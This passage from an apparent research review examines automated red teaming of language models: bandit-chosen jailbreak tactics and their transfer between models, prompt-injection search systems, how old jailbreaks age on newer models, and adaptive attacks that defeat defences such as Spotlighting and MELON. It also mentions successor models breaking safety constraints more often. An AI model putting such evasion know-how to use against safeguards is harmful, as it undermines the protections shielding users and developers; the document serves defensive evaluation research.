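The network receives the texts as embeddings, so a success with one tactic raises the estimates for tactics with similar meanings. The system also blocks any combination that has already succeeded, so the bandit has to find new combinations that resemble the successful ones.

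The researchers trained bandits for 10,000 trials on either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then used them for 5,000 trials on the other model with no further training. They tested an exploratory version of the bandit, which keeps trying unfamiliar combinations, and an aggressive version, which concentrates on combinations that have worked.

| New target and type of bandit | Random combination | Bandit trained on the other model | Bandit learning on the target itself |
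|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, exploratory | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B, aggressive | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, exploratory | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, aggressive | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

The transferred bandits' lead over random combination is too large to be due to chance, given the thousands of trials in each test. The aggressive bandit kept almost all of its advantage when transferred from Llama-3 to Mistral, but lost more than half in the other direction. Llama-3 was harder to break, so this fits the pattern for replayed attacks, which also transferred better from robust models to vulnerable ones.

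The last column understates what a bandit can learn on the target because it averages over all 10,000 trials, including the early ones before the bandit had learned anything. This could explain why the exploratory bandit trained on Mistral seems to do better on Llama-3 than one trained on Llama-3 itself.

Early trials matter most for speed. A transferred bandit should have its biggest lead at the start, and a new bandit may overtake it later. The researchers give only overall averages for the transferred bandits, so we can't tell whether or when that happens. They also didn't let a transferred bandit keep learning on the new target, which is how a tester would probably want to use it.

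Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* concludes that attackers who find weaknesses in one system get "a running start on others". This is true compared with random combination. On Llama-3, the aggressive bandit from Mistral would reduce the average number of attempts needed for a first success from about 11 to four.

The gain disappears if the training trials are counted. Training on Mistral and then attacking Llama-3 took 15,000 trials and produced about 1,270 successes on Llama-3. At the random rate, 15,000 trials on Llama-3 alone would produce about 1,310. The transfer is therefore useful to a tester who needed to test Mistral anyway or who will use the bandit on several more models. It is a poor reason to run the Mistral campaign otherwise, particularly as a bandit learning on Llama-3 had 4,500 successes in 10,000 trials.

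Many of those 4,500 successes were also similar to one another. They covered 1,052 different harmful requests, while random combination covered 864 with only 876 successes. The aggressive bandit thus had five times as many successes but covered only 22% more requests. The exploratory bandit had far fewer successes (1,552) but covered more requests (1,321). The researchers don't give these counts for the transferred bandits, but the transferred bandits' successful attacks were, on average, about as similar to one another as those of bandits trained on the target.

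The bandit may also have learned about the attacker model or the judge, since both stayed the same in the training and transfer tests. If the judge, Llama Guard 2, tends to flag harmless answers to certain requests, the bandit will learn to choose those requests, and its success rate will rise on any target. Rescoring the transferred attacks with a second judge would show how much the first judge's errors raise the success rate.

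The researchers used a different judge on HarmBench, where aggressive bandits succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral and 93.4% against Llama-3. But as Help Net Security points out, the test allowed 150 attempts per request and came after 10,000 training trials, so it is weak evidence about the speed of discovery.

### A test that would answer the question

To find out whether earlier experience speeds up later discovery, researchers would have to run cold and warm campaigns against a target that contributed nothing to the memory. They should freeze the memory before they choose the target, so that nobody can tailor the lessons to it. Each comparison needs at least four versions of the campaign:

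| Campaign | What the attacker starts with | Budget on the new target |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Nothing | B |
| Warm | Lessons from earlier campaigns | B |
| Irrelevant memory | The same amount of text, with lessons about an unrelated kind of system | B |
| Cold with extra budget | Nothing | B + C/n |

C is the budget used to build the memory, and n is the number of later campaigns that will share it. The extended cold campaign has the same total budget as the warm one when the warm campaign's total includes its share of C. The irrelevant memory is there to test whether the lessons themselves help, because extra text could change an attacker's behaviour just by making its prompt longer or encouraging it to plan. MemoAttack's results with randomly chosen methods also show that access to a memory can be of little help on its own.

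The four campaigns should use the same attacker model and judge, and the same cases in the same order. All four attackers should be able to learn during their campaigns, because a cold attacker that couldn't would be too easy to beat.

Hou and colleagues set a good example by keeping separate totals for the resources used in training and testing. In one of their experiments, SAVOR wrote a single attack for each of 200 test cases, but its memory drew on 2,880 earlier runs of the target agents. Counting both training and testing, that is about 15 runs per case if the memory is never used again. If the same memory were used for 2,000 cases, the figure would fall to about 2.4. Researchers should also count the tokens the attacker uses to read and write lessons, since an attacker with lessons from earlier tests could make fewer attempts but use more tokens on each.

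They would then plot the number of distinct findings against the money spent and mark the first finding on each curve. A campaign that finds nothing should stay in the results as a failure at the full budget. Reviewers who don't know which campaign produced each attack could group the attacks by cause and count weaknesses already recorded in the memory separately from new ones.

Most of the work in this comparison is repeating campaigns, because the number of attempts needed for a first success varies widely. In the earlier example, a warm start cut the average from 200 attempts to 117. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 cold and 80 warm campaigns, or roughly 25,000 attempts. Comparing the number of distinct findings over whole campaigns should take fewer repeats, because a total over many attempts varies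 less than the wait for one success.

Repeated runs on one target still provide little evidence about others, so the researchers would also need to test several targets from different developers. If warm campaigns beat cold ones on all of six unrelated targets, the probability of a result that lopsided in either direction by chance would be about 3% (2 ÷ 2^6).

A smaller version could start with ASPIRE, which already counts distinct vulnerabilities and works in rounds. If its warm campaigns beat cold ones on an equal budget but lost to cold ones that also received the budget spent on the earlier campaigns, developers should keep the lessons from campaigns they would run anyway, but not run extra campaigns just to build a memory.

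## When do old findings go out of date or mislead the search?

A developer who carries lessons from one campaign to the next runs two risks. The target may change so much that a stored attack or lesson no longer works. A lesson that still works may keep leading the attacker back to weaknesses the developer already knows about.

### The same attacks on newer models

When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 competition attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. These figures somewhat overstate the drop, because 344 of the attacks were selected for having broken Gemini 2.5 Pro. But selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 344 worked again, the other attacks would still have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro about 37% of the time. The success rate fell by roughly two-thirds in one generation, yet about 430 attacks still worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which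 wasn't in the competition.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found a steeper drop. Mitra ran an automated search against four generations of Google's open Gemma models and saved the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and harm category. He then replayed each generation's collection on the other three. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of a collection produced harmful answers on the model it came from, but 1.4–7.9% did so on other generations. Both rates are low partly because each collection includes attacks that never worked.

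The old attacks may even have been less effective than undisguised requests. When Mitra sent the models 400 harmful requests without any disguise, Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 11.3% of them. Attack collections from other generations succeeded only 4.5–6.7% of the time on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different mixes of requests, but a disguise that works on one model could plausibly confuse another. Gemma 3 didn't refuse 44–46% of the replayed attacks, but most of those answers were harmless.

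An earlier version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made transfer look 6 to 16 times as high as in the corrected figures. A lenient judge can therefore hide the fact that old findings have gone out of date. The corrected figures still rely on a small judge model and three runs per generation.

Newer models aren't always harder to break. In Mitra's tests, the search's success rate rose from 19.0% on Gemma 2 to 33.7% on Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% on Gemma 4. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families on the same 726 prompts. Attack success rates rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, but fell for the Pixtral and Qwen models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that success generally fell with each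 newer release.

How researchers choose the attacks probably explains part of this disagreement. Ford and colleagues used every prompt that their red-teamers wrote, whether or not it worked. The Arena's set contains only attacks that had succeeded on some older model, so its success rate would probably fall on a new model even if the new model were no safer overall. Developers can also train against published methods. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the success rate of one set of jailbreak strings on GPT models fell to about 5% after the strings were released, probably because of safety patches.

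Some old attacks last longer. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, although the researchers didn't measure how often. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and found that 20 succeeded at least half the time on six or more of ten models.

### Search methods age too

A stored attack method can go out of date, just as a finished attack can. He et al. compared ASPIRE with two earlier systems, VeriGrey and AgentXploit, which write and revise new injections for each case. Against agents based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the earlier systems succeeded on at most 0.7% of tests with any of four attacker models. VeriGrey had scored 67.8% on AgentDojo and 67.5% on AgentDyn against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. That earlier test used a slightly different measure of success and another attacker model, but these differences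 are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

ASPIRE succeeded on 52.4% of its AgentDojo tests against a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent, while earlier systems scored almost zero against the same agent. He et al. attribute the gap to the earlier systems' narrow search, which varies the planted text but keeps the harmful goal and the user's request fixed. ASPIRE chooses all three and can therefore pick easier goals, so the scores don't measure skill on the same task. They do show that the agent was still vulnerable despite the earlier systems' low scores.

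### Why a low score on old attacks doesn't show safety

If 300 old attacks all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that attacks of the same kind succeed less than 1% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But this doesn't measure how often other kinds of attack succeed, and a real attacker who learns that the old ones fail will try something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and put no tight limit on computing power, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

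One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with that information. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence built around known attacks can overfit to them.

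Fixed attacks now rarely succeed against the best chat models, but adaptive attacks still work on some requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. An adaptive tree search, which develops the most promising prompts and drops the rest, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

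Those percentages exaggerate the gap because they count each request six times for the fixed disguises but only once for the search, however many prompts the search tries. The disguises succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. The search's success rate was still at least eight times as high on Opus 4.8 and over 20 times as high on Fable 5.

### Old failures can mislead as well

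A memory of failed attacks can also go out of date. In Franco's tests, rewording a request once with a persuasive argument succeeded on only 0.42% of requests to Fable 5. On the next release, Fable 5.1, it succeeded on 7.63%, nearly as often as the full tree search. An attacker that had learned from Fable 5 to avoid persuasion would have neglected one of the lowest-effort ways to break Fable 5.1.

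The topic on which attempts succeeded most often also changed, from misinformation for Fable 5 (21.7%) to psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1 (45.6%).

Part of the increase may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. But the success rate of tree search rose only from 5.0% to 8.8%, so to explain the increase, the new attacker would have to be much better at persuasion and only slightly better at search. Rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would show how much of the increase comes from the attacker.

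### How past successes narrow a search

An accurate memory can still make a search less useful. Suppose the calendar assistant's developer already knows that forged invitations work 20% of the time. An attacker rewarded for successes will keep sending them and may never discover that the assistant also obeys instructions in attached files.

In ASPIRE's ablation, the Exploit expert, which pursues known leads, found 24 distinct vulnerabilities on its own. The Explore expert found 81 on its own, and the two together found 96. The benefit of combining them is hard to judge because He and colleagues don't say whether all three versions ran the same number of tests. If each expert kept its usual limit of eight tests per round when working alone, the full system ran up to twice as many tests as the Explore expert to find 15 more vulnerabilities.

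The experiment measured how the search narrowed within a run, so it applies to memory between runs only by analogy. The Exploit expert's leads came from ASPIRE's initial study of the target's tools, not from an earlier campaign. A large memory from many targets might offer more varied leads, and ASPIRE's memory includes advice to abandon routes it has tested enough. But a memory full of successes with one trick could narrow the search from the first attempt.

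*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that an attacker did worse overall when shown its earlier attempts at a request than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

Success rates alone won't reveal narrowing. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the attacker, ASPIRE succeeded on 42.3% of AgentDyn tests, compared with 37.8% for the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Flash-Lite's confirmed vulnerabilities were concentrated in fewer types of harm. He and colleagues measure this with normalised entropy:

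evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K) ÷ ln K

Here K is the number of types of harm and each p is one type's share of the vulnerabilities. With four types, an equal split scores 1, while a split of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% scores 0.42. Flash-Lite scored 0.59 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.90.

### Regression testing and discovery

Stored attacks work well for regression testing, which checks whether a known fault has returned. Discovery looks for faults that nobody has recorded. A developer needs both after an update, but should report the results separately.

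Regression tests are worthwhile because updates can make models less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine older models and their successors on the same 40 scenarios. Five successors broke safety constraints less often than the older models, and four broke them more often. The largest increase, for Grok, was 22.8 percentage points. The researchers propose using these scenarios as regression tests in the same way, though they aren't a store of attacks.

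One failed replay isn't enough to show that a repair worked, since many attacks only work some of the time. If an attack used to work with probability r, the chance that k independent replays all fail without any repair is (1 − r)^k. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs:

k > ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r)

| Earlier success rate | Replays needed, all failing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |

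The single replays by Dziemian and colleagues can therefore show how a whole collection has aged, but not whether a particular fault has gone.

Even 29 failed replays show only that this payload has stopped working. The developer may have trained the model to recognise the payload's wording, so the tester should also try new payloads that exploit the same weakness, preferably ones the developer hasn't seen. To keep their benchmark current, Dziemian and colleagues plan to update it every quarter with attacks from new competitions.

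### Recording the conditions

A stored success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the evaluation procedure could move a family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. When the researchers repeated unchanged requests, the success rate was 100% if the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% if it assessed the content of the answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers couldn't always reproduce published success rates.

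A useful record would therefore include the model version, harness, attack channel, judge, number of attempts and date, along with anything the attack depends on. AHA's concepts from DTap barely worked on AgentDyn, possibly because some relied on services that keep their state between steps. If that dependency had been recorded, a tester would have known before the first attempt that those concepts might not transfer.

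These studies show that missing details can mislead a tester, but they don't measure how much a fuller record would help the next search. ASPIRE stores the context in which each lesson applies, but He and colleagues didn't test a version without that context.

### Giving old evidence less weight

A system can also reduce the influence of old results without deleting them. Suppose fake IT notices worked in 12 of 40 attempts on a calendar assistant, and the developer has since updated the assistant twice. If the system halves the weight of old results at each update, the record counts as 3 successes in 10 attempts. The estimated success rate is still 30%, but new evidence can change it faster. After ten failures on the updated assistant, the estimate falls to 15% (3 of 20), compared with 24% (12 of 50) without the discount.

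The system should discount failures in the same way. Otherwise it would need many attempts on Fable 5.1 to overturn a long record of failed persuasion on Fable 5.

ASPIRE similarly weakens or suppresses a stored lesson that conflicts with evidence from the new target. There is little evidence that this helps, because He and colleagues tested the memory as a whole and never removed this step. The best discount rate is also unknown. The drop from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro would justify a heavy discount, but a minor update might change very little.

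### Reserving part of the budget

The most direct protection against narrowing is to make some attempts without guidance from earlier findings. Suppose the tester of the calendar assistant has 200 attempts, and each unguided attempt has a 2% chance of exposing the attached-file weakness. Making 40 of them unguided gives a 55% chance of finding it (1 − 0.98^40), and making 100 unguided gives an 87% chance. If guided attempts succeed 20% of the time, replacing 40 of them with unguided attempts loses about eight successes, probably all through the known invitation weakness. That loss is small if the developer already has enough examples to repair the invitation weakness.

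ASPIRE's ablation supports reserving some of the budget for exploration, but it doesn't show how much to reserve. The Explore expert is also still partly guided, since it uses what ASPIRE has learned about the current target and can draw on the strategy memory. A stricter approach would hide the memory from some attempts and compare the distinct vulnerabilities found with and without it.

The right split between regression tests and exploration probably depends on what changed. After a small update, a developer could reasonably spend most of the budget on regression tests, but a major redesign calls for more exploration. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and it was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 in every one of Mitra's runs. Mitra can't show that the change made it more vulnerable, but he recommends a full safety re-evaluation after any architectural change of that kind.
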